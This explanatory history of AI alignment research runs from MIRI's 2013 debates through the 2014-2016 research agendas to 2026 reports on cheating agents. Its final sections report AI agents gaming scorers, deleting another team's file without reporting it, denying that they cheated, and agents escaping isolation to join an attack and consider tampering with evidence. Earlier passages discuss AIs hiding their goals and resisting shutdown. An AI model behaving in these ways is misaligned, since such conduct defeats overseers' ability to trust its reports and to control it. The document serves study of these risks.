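Steinhardt had the impression that Yudkowsky did not trust any statistical guarantee. Yudkowsky said he trusted such guarantees for what they actually covered. If 1,000 independent draws from a barrel all turned out well, he would fully accept that the next draw had less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing.

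As in the AGISim example, the same evidence lets testers say with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate itself is below roughly 0.3 per cent. Yudkowsky's lower number is the chance that the next trial will fail. A rule devised by the mathematician Laplace puts that chance at 1/1,002 if every failure rate was equally likely before testing.

Both figures require the next case to come from the same barrel. Suppose that a fraction q of the cases a system meets after its release are of a kind that never came up in testing. The trials give no information about these, and in the worst case the system fails in all of them. The upper limit on its failure rate is then

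(1 − q) × 0.3% + q × 100%

| Share of cases unlike any in the tests | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 1% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 10.3% |
| All | 100% |

A million clean trials would reduce the first term to almost nothing but leave the second as it was.

Yudkowsky called this the problem of *context change*, and he thought nearly everything would be new for a superintelligence. It could do things no earlier version had been able to try, and each time it rewrote its code, it would become a slightly different system from the one people had tested. His example was a variation on his story about the AI that fills the galaxy with smiles. In this version, the AI has made people happy in each of its last 10,000 trials, at a stage when it can make them smile only by making them happy. Its programmers conclude that it values happiness, but it values smiles, and it stops making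 people happy once it can produce smiles directly.

Steinhardt and Amodei, like Hibbard before them, thought an AI with such a detailed model of people was unlikely to make so crude a mistake. Yudkowsky answered that the programmers, not the AI, had misunderstood, because they had only watched its behaviour and did not know its goal.

Steinhardt argued more generally that the world changes all the time, so a system that blindly repeats whatever worked before will break long before it becomes dangerous, for instance when a website moves to a new address. Any AI that reaches human ability, he argued, must already be robust to many changes. He pointed to the brain, which has no single small part that makes the decisions and usually keeps working after damage. Amodei added that many potentially dangerous AIs might fail early because they misunderstood the world, so safety and the ability to work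 would tend to go together.

Yudkowsky thought brains were robust mainly to the kinds of change their ancestors had encountered, and gave high-fructose corn syrup as an example of something new to them. He agreed that an AI has to work in order to be safe, but denied that it has to be safe in order to work.

Steinhardt's argument is strong when a change would make the system incompetent, because people would see the failure and fix it, or the system would never become capable enough to matter. But the smile-maker stays competent. An ordinary change in the world would expose its real goal only if the change separated smiles from happiness while the system was still weak, and someone noticed. That could well happen, since drugs, politeness and posed photographs all produce smiles without much happiness. Testers who looked for such cases would learn far more than those who ran another 10,000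 similar trials.

### What did Yudkowsky want to prove?

Amodei summed up the dispute as two reactions to complexity. Everyone agreed that an AGI would be vastly harder to predict than a spacecraft. Yudkowsky seemed to conclude that people should try harder to get formal guarantees, while Steinhardt seemed to conclude that they should move towards statistical ones.

Yudkowsky accepted this only in part. He considered logic a bad fit for the outside world, which is uncertain, and did not hope to prove theorems about it. He wanted theorems about the AI's reasoning, for example that each rewrite could be expected to improve how it handled probabilities. He mainly wanted to keep errors from building up. If each rewrite had an independent 99.9 per cent chance of preserving the AI's goals, they would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites. At 99.99999 per cent for each rewrite,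 that chance would be 99.99 per cent. Yudkowsky said he would gladly accept a guarantee with that many nines, but he did not believe that testing could get a superintelligence even to 90 per cent.

Muehlhauser's model was a Mars mission, in which engineers test some parts, prove properties of others and add spare hardware. Steinhardt objected that Mars rovers benefit from an unusually simple environment, because there isn't much in space.

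Steinhardt had assumed that MIRI thought any AGI project would have to overcome the obstacle from Löb's theorem, which stops an agent from vouching for its successor's proofs. Yudkowsky said that a real AI might never run into it. He valued the problem because it was precise enough for other people to start working on, and he was puzzled that he had so often failed to get this across. His explanation makes the claim for the work more modest and harder to attack. It also confirms that MIRI had picked its best-known problem partly because it was easy to give to other people.

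In a further conversation in January 2014, summarised by MIRI (2014), Steinhardt told Muehlhauser he did not think it a "slam-dunk" that people need to prove systems safe. He preferred to start with existing programs and work up to more complex ones. Muehlhauser agreed that this could yield insights, but doubted that a self-improving AGI belonged on the same scale as a self-driving car, because people could not simply test the AGI, turn it off, adjust it and test it again.

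Muehlhauser hoped for a small, formally verified core that made the AI's decisions, surrounded by unverified components for vision and movement. Computer scientists had already verified seL4, the core of an operating system, in this way. Steinhardt thought researchers were fairly good at proving that a program meets a formal requirement, but that it was much harder to write requirements that match what people intuitively want. In his view, few worked on this harder problem because they saw no good approach. Goertzel had raised the same difficulty in 2010. Muehlhauser and Steinhardt agreed that it was worth studying how to generate programs automatically from a specification, and both guessed that this might prove more useful than decision theory.

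### Could people read the machine's mind?

If the programmers in the smile example could have inspected the AI's goal, they would not have needed to infer it from its behaviour. Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because an AI's internal workings were easier to make transparent than he thought. Amodei called this the "linchpin" of the debate.

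Yudkowsky was pessimistic about transparency because AI researchers usually found an algorithm that worked, tried to understand it afterwards, and used it even if they couldn't. Steinhardt thought that getting a system to work and understanding it went together, since programmers have to understand a system to some extent to debug it. Yudkowsky also believed that the old enthusiasm for mysterious neural networks was over, and said that they had "lost". Steinhardt replied that they were "the hottest thing around". He was right, but the later success of neural networks supports Yudkowsky's pessimism about transparency, because developers went on to build enormous ones that they only partly understood.

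The group also argued over whether an AI would form a concept of human values as a by-product of learning about people. Yudkowsky doubted it. He argued that an AI predicting what people will approve of needs a concept that includes every way of fooling them, and that nothing in that task would lead it to work out what a person would want without biases such as feeling losses more keenly than equal gains. Steinhardt replied that a good predictor would distinguish between people who agree because they have thought something through, people who respond to an emotional appeal, and people whose brains someone has tampered with. He thought that among perhaps a thousand such concepts, one would be close to what he called his "actual desires". He conceded that the AI might not treat that concept as special and that nothing would connect it to the AI's actions. On his view, designers would still have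 to find the right concept inside the AI and make the AI act on it, though they would not have to supply a description of human values.

### Were mathematicians the right recruits?

Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the work, and Karnofsky wanted MIRI to spend more time with people who built AI. Karnofsky believed that academics mainly lacked what he called *cause neutrality*, the habit of choosing a problem by its importance. If MIRI could get good researchers to work on Friendly AI for any reason, he expected their other abilities to be enough. He thought the problem was far too hard for Yudkowsky and a team Yudkowsky had trained, and needed a large field like string theory.

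Yudkowsky thought other skills were missing too, including the computer security expert's habit of asking how an idea could go wrong. He kept seeing people invent theories of Friendly AI without asking this. Karnofsky answered that people say foolish things about any subject they have not taken seriously, and improve once it becomes a real field. Amodei pointed out that the argument was circular, because all Yudkowsky's evidence that others lacked the necessary skill came from Friendly AI, where he also judged what counted as good work. When Amodei asked for an example from another field, Yudkowsky's only example was that security experts get special training in finding flaws.

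They also disagreed about how to present a problem. Amodei thought a clear description in ordinary English would be enough, because academics know how to turn one into mathematics. Yudkowsky expected to have to solve 50 to 80 per cent of a problem before anyone else could finish it. He then posed a sample problem to Steinhardt, asking for an agent that pursues a goal but has no incentive to stop people from switching it off.

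Steinhardt suggested a program that checks an input every thousand steps and halts if it reads a 1. Yudkowsky replied that this described the computer, not the mind running on it, and that an agent that wanted to build the tallest possible stack of blocks would still put its hand in front of the shutdown button. Steinhardt eventually agreed that the harder version was worth solving, but thought several other problems had to come first. The exchange gives each side some support, since Steinhardt needed a long explanation to see what the question was, but by the end he understood it and was proposing how to break it down.

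MIRI's review of 2013 provides better evidence. Its five workshops attracted 35 researchers, almost all under 30. Fifteen had doctorates, including nine in mathematics and four in computer science, but only three held university posts at assistant professor level or above. The workshops led to new results and two planned hires, but to less independent work than Muehlhauser had hoped. He had also learned that people made more progress when they thought about how an AI would use a result than when they treated it as a puzzle. This weakens one of the original arguments for mathematics, that people could contribute without sharing MIRI's concerns. The leading researchers he approached complained most often that MIRI's problems were not formal or clear enough.

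### Whose AI would it be?

Karnofsky asked whether MIRI meant to build a Friendly AI itself or to produce knowledge for everyone. Yudkowsky said that a Friendly AI did not have to be built "in MIRI's basement", but that the project building it would have to be far more concerned with safety than any he could see. Muehlhauser volunteered the common objection, which he considered quite reasonable, that it was hard to see how a team at a non-profit could build a Friendly AI before the rest of the world built some kind of AGI.

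Karnofsky's alternative was a public field whose members understood the danger and agreed to be careful. Yudkowsky could not see how everyone could learn to build a Friendly AI without somebody learning to build an unfriendly one five years earlier. Karnofsky replied that people had sometimes agreed to hold back a dangerous technology until they were ready, often after a government took control of it.

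They then argued about whether governments would listen. Yudkowsky recalled that the physicist Leo Szilard had warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons through a letter signed by Einstein, but doubted that such a letter would work in 2013. Amodei pointed out that NASA took asteroids seriously, and believed that DARPA, the American military research agency, had once declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns. Yudkowsky thought officials could understand biological dangers up to a point, but not the dangers of nanotechnology or AI. Neither side had a case that closely resembled AI. No investors stood to profit from asteroids, and in 1939 the American government had a powerful military reason to act on Szilard's warning because it wanted to build the bomb first.

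MIRI's stated aim moved somewhat closer to Karnofsky's. According to its *2014 review* (2015), MIRI's core goal since early 2013 had been to help create a field of research on the technical problems of highly capable AI. Muehlhauser had found earlier academic work related to every open problem Yudkowsky had described, and concluded that researchers could present Friendly AI as ordinary philosophy, logic or computer science. But Karnofsky wanted a field whose researchers would decide for themselves which problems mattered, and in 2013 MIRI was still choosing the problems.

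## The agendas of 2014 to 2016 and what became of them

Between the end of 2014 and the summer of 2016, safety researchers published four lists of problems they wanted people to work on. MIRI wrote two, and the Future of Life Institute published another alongside an open letter to the AI profession. The fourth, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, came from six machine-learning researchers, three of whom already knew MIRI's arguments well. Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt had questioned MIRI's strategy at the October 2013 meeting, and Paul Christiano had worked on its mathematics of self-reference. The lists overlap, but the researchers disagreed about how much anyone could know in advance about the machines that would need controlling.

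### Four tests for a problem

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the title MIRI later gave its first agenda, set out three challenges. An agent must reliably pursue the goals its makers give it. The makers must be able to specify good goals. And because early systems are bound to contain mistakes, the agent must help its programmers correct it. Nobody had a design for such an agent, so Soares and Fallenstein asked what people could usefully begin without one. They chose topics that passed four tests:

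- *Tractable.* The problem is concrete enough for someone to make progress now. Most of the work of aligning a real system fails this test, because it can't start until there is a working design.
- *Uncrowded.* Few people study the problem, and ordinary AI research may not solve it along the way. Soares and Fallenstein considered program verification crucial but left it out, because a lively community was already working on it.
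- *Focused.* A solution helps people build aligned systems in particular. Research that makes AI more capable in general could produce powerful machines before anyone has the tools to use them safely.
- *Impossible to leave to later systems.* Early AIs may do much of the remaining science themselves, but people can't safely hand every problem over to them.

Image recognition, for example, is tractable but meets none of the other criteria. Thousands of people study it, progress on it makes AI more capable generally, and a good automated engineer could improve it even if that engineer's own vision was poor at first. But nobody can safely leave the problem of designing an AI that does not deceive its programmers to an AI that may have a reason to deceive them.

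Soares and Fallenstein also thought people must understand a task before they delegate it. Someone who knows probability theory can ask a machine for faster approximations to ideal reasoning, because the theory defines what the machine should approximate. Without the theory, a person could only ask for good ways to revise their confidence in a claim, and would struggle to judge the answer.

None of the tests measures how much a problem matters. MIRI relied on a separate claim to argue that these problems were important, namely that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would face them whatever its design. Outside reviewers later doubted that claim.

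### A circuit that became a radio

Six topics met the criteria. Four concerned reliable reasoning: realistic models of the world, decision theory, logical uncertainty, and trust in agents smarter than oneself. The other two concerned tolerating programmers' errors and learning what to value.

Soares and Fallenstein used a 2002 experiment to argue that testing alone would not make such systems safe. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell had used an evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would never have found this solution in a simulation that contained only the parts its designers thought relevant. The oscillator would have passed a test in the same laboratory but might have failed in a room without computers.

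They therefore wanted not only tests but also an exact statement of the problem a system is meant to solve and an explanation of why the system should solve it. The explanation had to wait for a real system, but they thought people could start on the statement.

Soares and Fallenstein's discussion of world models shows how much work remained. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner that receives a stream of bits and predicts the next one. Like Legg and Hutter's later score for intelligence, his method gives more weight to simpler environments. This defines learning precisely, but only for a learner outside its world, like someone watching television. A real AI runs on a computer inside the world it studies, and its actions can damage that computer. Soares and Fallenstein asked which possible worlds contain a given agent, how to rank those worlds by simplicity, and how to score the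 agent's performance.

They also included the problem of de Blanc's ontological crisis, for which MIRI still had no general solution.

### An agenda anyone could sign

Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark wrote the Future of Life Institute's research priorities of January 2015. Russell co-wrote the leading AI textbook, and Dewey had proposed the value-learning agent in 2011. Thousands of people, including many prominent AI researchers, signed the accompanying letter.

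The document starts with unemployment, legal liability, autonomous weapons and privacy. Its technical part divides safety into four subjects. *Verification* means checking that a system meets its specification, for example that a self-driving car's braking code always does what the specification requires. *Validity* means making sure that a system that meets its specification also behaves well, since a car that brakes for every plastic bag may meet its specification and still cause accidents. *Security* means keeping intruders out, and *control* means making sure people can correct the system once it is running. The document then applies the same four subjects to much more capable AI, where it cites MIRI's research problems among many others.

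"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" made a milder case than MIRI's. It argued that because AI was succeeding and attracting investment, research should aim to make it beneficial as well as capable. A reader could agree without believing in an intelligence explosion. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million, and in July 2015 it awarded about $7 million to 37 projects. The priorities were broad, which made them easy to endorse but less useful for choosing between projects, since they ruled out very little.

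### Two agendas for machine learning

MIRI's second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), by Jessica Taylor, Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, listed eight problems that would arise if advanced AI resembled the machine learning of the time. One was how a system could notice when its training examples left a new case undecided. Another was how to train a system to help its overseer judge its work. Wei Dai later recalled that MIRI was by then moving away from CEV and towards a more limited AI that would carry out one task important enough to end the danger from other projects.

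For such an AI, it would help to be able to pursue a goal without going to extremes. Taylor had proposed a *quantilizer*, which starts from the range of actions a person might take. A maximiser looks for the action with the highest expected score, however bizarre it is. A quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of the human range. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so

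expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the human range

If people doing a task cause a disaster once in a million attempts and q is 1 per cent, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000 attempts. Lowering q improves the system's results but weakens this guarantee. The guarantee also applies only to a single attempt, so a quantilizer that makes 10,000 attempts a day could cause a disaster daily.

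*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in June 2016, a month before MIRI's list. Amodei, Steinhardt, Christiano, Chris Olah, John Schulman and Dan Mané wrote about accidents, meaning harm that nobody intended and that results from poor design. They used a cleaning robot to introduce five problems:

- *Side effects.* The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
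- *Reward hacking.* It covers a mess so that it no longer sees one.
- *Scalable oversight.* It has to tell rubbish from lost property without asking about every object.
- *Safe exploration.* It tries new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- *Distributional shift.* It learned to clean offices and now works in a factory.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argued that safety research could be justified without invoking extreme scenarios, and it suggested experiments on existing programs. One would test whether an agent that has to move a block avoids vases in its way without being told to. Another was a more realistic version of Ring and Orseau's delusion box.

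| Agenda | Assumption about future AI | Problems chosen | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2014 | As little as possible | Six, mostly about ideal reasoning | Theory must come first where mistakes could be fatal |
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | Covers both present and much more capable AI | Economics, law, verification, validity, security, control | AI is succeeding, and society should make sure it benefits |
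| MIRI, 2016 | Like current machine learning but far more capable | Eight, including oversight and mild optimisation | Advanced AI may come from familiar methods |
| *Concrete Problems*, 2016 | Develops from existing systems | Five sources of accidents | The problems already arise and will grow |

MIRI's second list and *Concrete Problems* overlapped a good deal. Both, for example, included the problem of how to limit an AI's side effects. But MIRI wanted methods that would still work when the system was much cleverer than its overseers, while *Concrete Problems* favored starting with methods that could be measured.

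### What reviewers thought of the mathematics

Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky had by then become an advocate of work on AI risk, examined MIRI's research in 2016. Seven computer science professors, a graduate student and Open Philanthropy's technical advisers assessed five papers from the theoretical programme. Some found parts of the work novel and impressive, but Open Philanthropy concluded that the research had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other technical work on AI safety. It called this view "particularly tentative", and some advisers thought a version of the programme could be very valuable if MIRI pursued it well. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, partly in return for MIRI's participation in the review.

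Amodei and Christiano, who co-wrote a rival agenda, were among the advisers who helped judge MIRI's. That is a reason for some caution about the verdict, but the professors had no such stake in it.

In 2017 Dewey, who by then led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published a longer assessment. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write detailed arguments for MIRI's theory, but found a simple one most persuasive: people who do not know how an AI ought to reason will make many mistakes in designing one, and even minor mistakes could be catastrophic. Dewey agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory. He nevertheless gave MIRI's approach only about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI, even if it matured and little other alignment research was done. He lowered the figure to about 10 per cent to account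 for the chance that other research would make the theory unnecessary.

He had three main reasons for doubt:

- *There was no precedent.* Dewey knew of no case in which people had used a complete theory of ideal reasoning to design a practical AI or repair one. Two accomplished researchers told him that AIXI had inspired them, but he considered this much weaker evidence.
- *Few AI researchers were persuaded.* He would have expected more support if the approach were very promising, especially from researchers who took the danger seriously.
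- *There was a more promising alternative.* Developers could train an AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, which suited existing methods.

Dewey saw a problem with the second reason. He thought MIRI's decision theory was a major advance in philosophy, yet few philosophers had taken it up. He blamed poor communication and MIRI's position outside the universities. MIRI's work on AI might be undervalued for the same reasons. He doubted this because the reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately, and because researchers at Russell's centre in Berkeley were happily working on other problems MIRI had raised, such as how to keep an AI open to correction.

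For the alternative, Dewey relied on Christiano's argument that an AI needs only a vague understanding of people to know that they would not approve of being killed. Christiano argued that an AI that starts with a roughly correct idea of what people want will ask them, avoid manipulating them, and improve its idea from their answers. He compared this to landing anywhere in a large crater and ending up at the bottom. If Christiano was right, human value is much less fragile in practice than Yudkowsky feared. But the argument requires the AI to act on what it understands, and Dewey accepted that a system might conceal the most serious failures until it was powerful.

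Soares replied with an example from programming. In the early 1970s the designers of the language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character rather than store its length. The decision looked minor, but it was still causing security holes decades later. He feared similar early choices in AI design. He did not expect AGI code to be free of bugs or to come with a proof of safety, and he thought a system with a serious flaw would most likely just not work.

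He added that MIRI studied logical uncertainty because any realistic reasoner has to deal with it, not to prevent a particular disaster. This is a reasonable case for basic science, but it makes the theory's usefulness very hard to check, since nobody can point to a failure the theory would have prevented.

Dewey still supported keeping MIRI at about its existing size, because other funders would probably neglect the work. Later in 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. By then, a machine-learning expert had written a very favourable review of *Logical Induction*.

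### MIRI's verdict on its own research

In the same year, MIRI moved most of its effort to a new programme that involved much more engineering. It later announced that it would keep results secret by default. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue it as their main work. Outsiders could not tell what had gone wrong because they had seen so little of the programme. His verdict did not cover the theorems of 2014, and MIRI went on supporting the theory on a smaller scale. But MIRI soon came to think that the whole field, itself included, had made little progress compared with what safety would require.

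In January 2024 MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that the institute would put policy and communication before research. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of the staff more than they expected. In an autumn 2023 poll, most of MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until AGI. The public and politicians had also taken warnings more seriously than MIRI had predicted. Bourgon wrote that policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but that every other plan MIRI knew of was even less likely to. In a note to the announcement, one staff member disagreed, arguing that MIRI was better at research and should produce technical evidence for regulators and the companies' decision-makers.

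MIRI wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI more intelligent than people. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* named policymakers as MIRI's main audience and asked governments and AI companies to at least install an "off-switch" they could use later. MIRI's agent foundations team left that year. Commenters on *MIRI updates*, a newsletter posted to LessWrong, complained that the team's former members had no institution and little funding. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee still argued that the team had been an obviously good investment at the time.

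According to MIRI, the fundraiser brought in $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching funds, well short of its $6 million target. MIRI (2025) planned to spend 2026 working out how governments could halt superintelligence and helping others who were raising the alarm. The June newsletter *Announcing* (2026) described a daily news service, six new papers by MIRI's technical governance team and a sample treaty. The team had compared four possible policies and considered a global halt the only one without an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

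In early December 2026, MIRI's latest posts were about policy and public campaigning, including a memo on why people may not be able to "pull the plug" on a rogue AI. MIRI was also running *Do not accept*, an advertising campaign and petition that presents the risks of AI as terms and conditions that companies have accepted on the public's behalf. rcc (2026) welcomed the campaign in *rcc's Shortform* but objected that its film never explains what superintelligence is or why it would lead to extinction.

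Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares, now MIRI's president, thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. MIRI cut back its public outreach in 2013 to concentrate on mathematics, but has since largely shifted from mathematics back to outreach.

### From the cleaning robot to cheating agents

The accidents that *Concrete Problems* described soon proved easy to produce. In December 2016 OpenAI described a program that had learned to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and never finished the race, but scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

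Developers and outside organisations now test trained models for the same fault in ordinary work. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported on five leading models to which it had given computer-security tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked.

In December, the security company Gray Swan published a wider comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent had to free space in a shared store of software files. It deleted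 a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, a harmful side effect like the cleaning robot's broken vase, and did not report the deletion.

The results vary enormously. This selection combines figures from Gray Swan with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

| Model | Developer | Average share of runs with cheating |
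|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The gap between Google's two models suggests that frequent cheating by AI agents is avoidable. But even a model with the best score, 0.8 per cent, could be quite unreliable at a particular kind of work. It would get that average if it cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. And if its rate in use matched the average, it would cheat in about 8,000 of every million tasks.

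Agents in use also meet situations that no tester has thought of. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. According to MIRI's campaign site, the agents set up their own message board, and around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One in five showed interest in tampering with the evidence. InternetUA adds that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Like Bird and Layzell's circuit, they used a way to get a high score that their designers had not considered.

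The same article mentions Anthropic research from August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. This finding makes reward hacking a possible early sign of the dangers MIRI worried about, as well as a nuisance for customers. It also supports Steinhardt's view that researchers can learn something about advanced AI from existing systems.

### Did the field lose its ambition?

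In 2026 Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and in AI governance before turning to agent foundations, began a series of LessWrong posts about what had gone wrong. He argued that the field had once treated alignment as a deep scientific problem but had since settled for improving one model after another. He wrote that a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic had told him the best way to follow the company's progress was to use Claude and see how aligned it was.

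Ngo thinks this is the wrong kind of knowledge for the task. A good scientific theory can apply far beyond the cases that inspired it, as Newton's mechanics did, whereas we may learn nothing about a much more intelligent model by repairing a weaker one. He admits that he has a stake in the conclusion, since he now works on agent foundations, and adds that he was fairly dismissive of the subject for his first five years in the field.

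He places much of the blame on Open Philanthropy, which he says chose its grants by prestige. In 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million, university groups almost $10 million and OpenAI $30 million. Ngo also cites a report that OpenAI received only $133 million in donations in total. If so, Open Philanthropy supplied more than a fifth of that money and helped to build one of the companies now racing to develop AGI.

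Wei Dai replied that MIRI's own strategy had been no better. MIRI had planned for years to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team that might include only one philosopher, and he thought more money in 2016 would have paid for an attempt. Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Dai cited its plans from around 2013, which he had never seen MIRI clearly retract, and what a former MIRI researcher had told him. Ngo answered that the plan would at least have failed gracefully, because its first step was to understand agents rather than to spend huge sums on systems nobody understood.

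Vladimir Slepnev, who first showed that two FairBots cooperate, doubted that agent foundations had much connection with the AIs people are now building, and called it "only" an extremely enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy. Another commenter thought intelligence was probably too complicated for a theory like those in physics. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin. His reply is a fair reason to keep looking for such a theory, but it isn't evidence that MIRI was looking in the right place.

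Another commenter wrote that events had vindicated the approach of Amodei and Christiano. Ngo agreed that they had correctly predicted that developers could get close to AGI without fundamentally new insights into intelligence, but he denied that this justified their research strategy. The distinction is sound, since a correct forecast about how people will build AI does not show that they can make it safe. But the forecast does count against the 2014 agenda, which depended on its theory being useful for whatever systems people eventually built.

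Ngo's argument about money is weaker. MIRI moved its main effort away from agent foundations in the same year that Open Philanthropy gave it $3.75 million, so a shortage of funds can't fully explain why the theory stayed small. It is also unclear whether more theory would have been safer. One reader asked for an insight that would help alignment without helping people build more capable AI, and suggested that the theory of expected utility had probably sped up reinforcement learning. That request matches MIRI's 2014 test of focus, which researchers still find hard to apply.

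### What would a machine-checked proof prove?

Some early opposition to provable safety was about the difficulty of the proofs. Goertzel doubted that anyone could prove a realistic AGI safe, and one of his critics agreed that such a long proof would be as likely to contain mistakes as the program. The worry about mistakes is now much weaker. AI systems have proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, and can write their proofs in languages such as Lean, where a computer checks every step. A reader still has to trust the checking program and understand what the theorem states, but doesn't have to follow the argument.

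The labor that proofs require is also becoming less of an obstacle. The team behind seL4, the verified operating-system core that Muehlhauser admired, spent about 20 person-years on fewer than 10,000 lines of code. If AI can do such work in days, engineers can ask for proofs about far more of their software.

But Goertzel had also doubted that anyone could say precisely what to prove, and faster proofs do not resolve that doubt. Suppose an engineer asks an AI for a heating program and a proof that it never heats a room above 25 degrees. A program that never turns the heating on meets this requirement, so the checker will accept the proof. The missing requirement is easy to see here. It is far harder to state mathematically that an AI never misleads its users, because the statement would have to define "misleading" for every possible conversation and connect that definition to billions of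 numbers in a neural network. If the requirement has a gap, an AI that looks for the easiest program to verify may find it, much as the *CoastRunners* boat found the lagoon.

A proof also covers only what its model of the world includes. A theorem about the components in Bird and Layzell's circuit would not have covered the radio, because nobody had included one in the circuit diagram.

Proofs look more promising for the simpler software around an AI. An engineer can state exactly which network addresses a sealed test environment may contact and ask for a proof that it contacts no others. Such a proof would limit what dishonest agents inside the environment could reach, provided the hardware met the proof's assumptions, but it would not make the agents honest.

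The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a new non-profit whose founders include cryptographers, aims to specify safety properties in advance and design systems that meet them. It argues, as MIRI did in 2014, that tests can find failures but can't rule out important kinds of failure. It hopes first for precise definitions of safety, and then for maps of what is and isn't achievable. Cryptography is an encouraging model because its researchers turned vague ideas such as secrecy into definitions that engineers could use, but Wei Dai had cited the field's mistaken security proofs as a warning.
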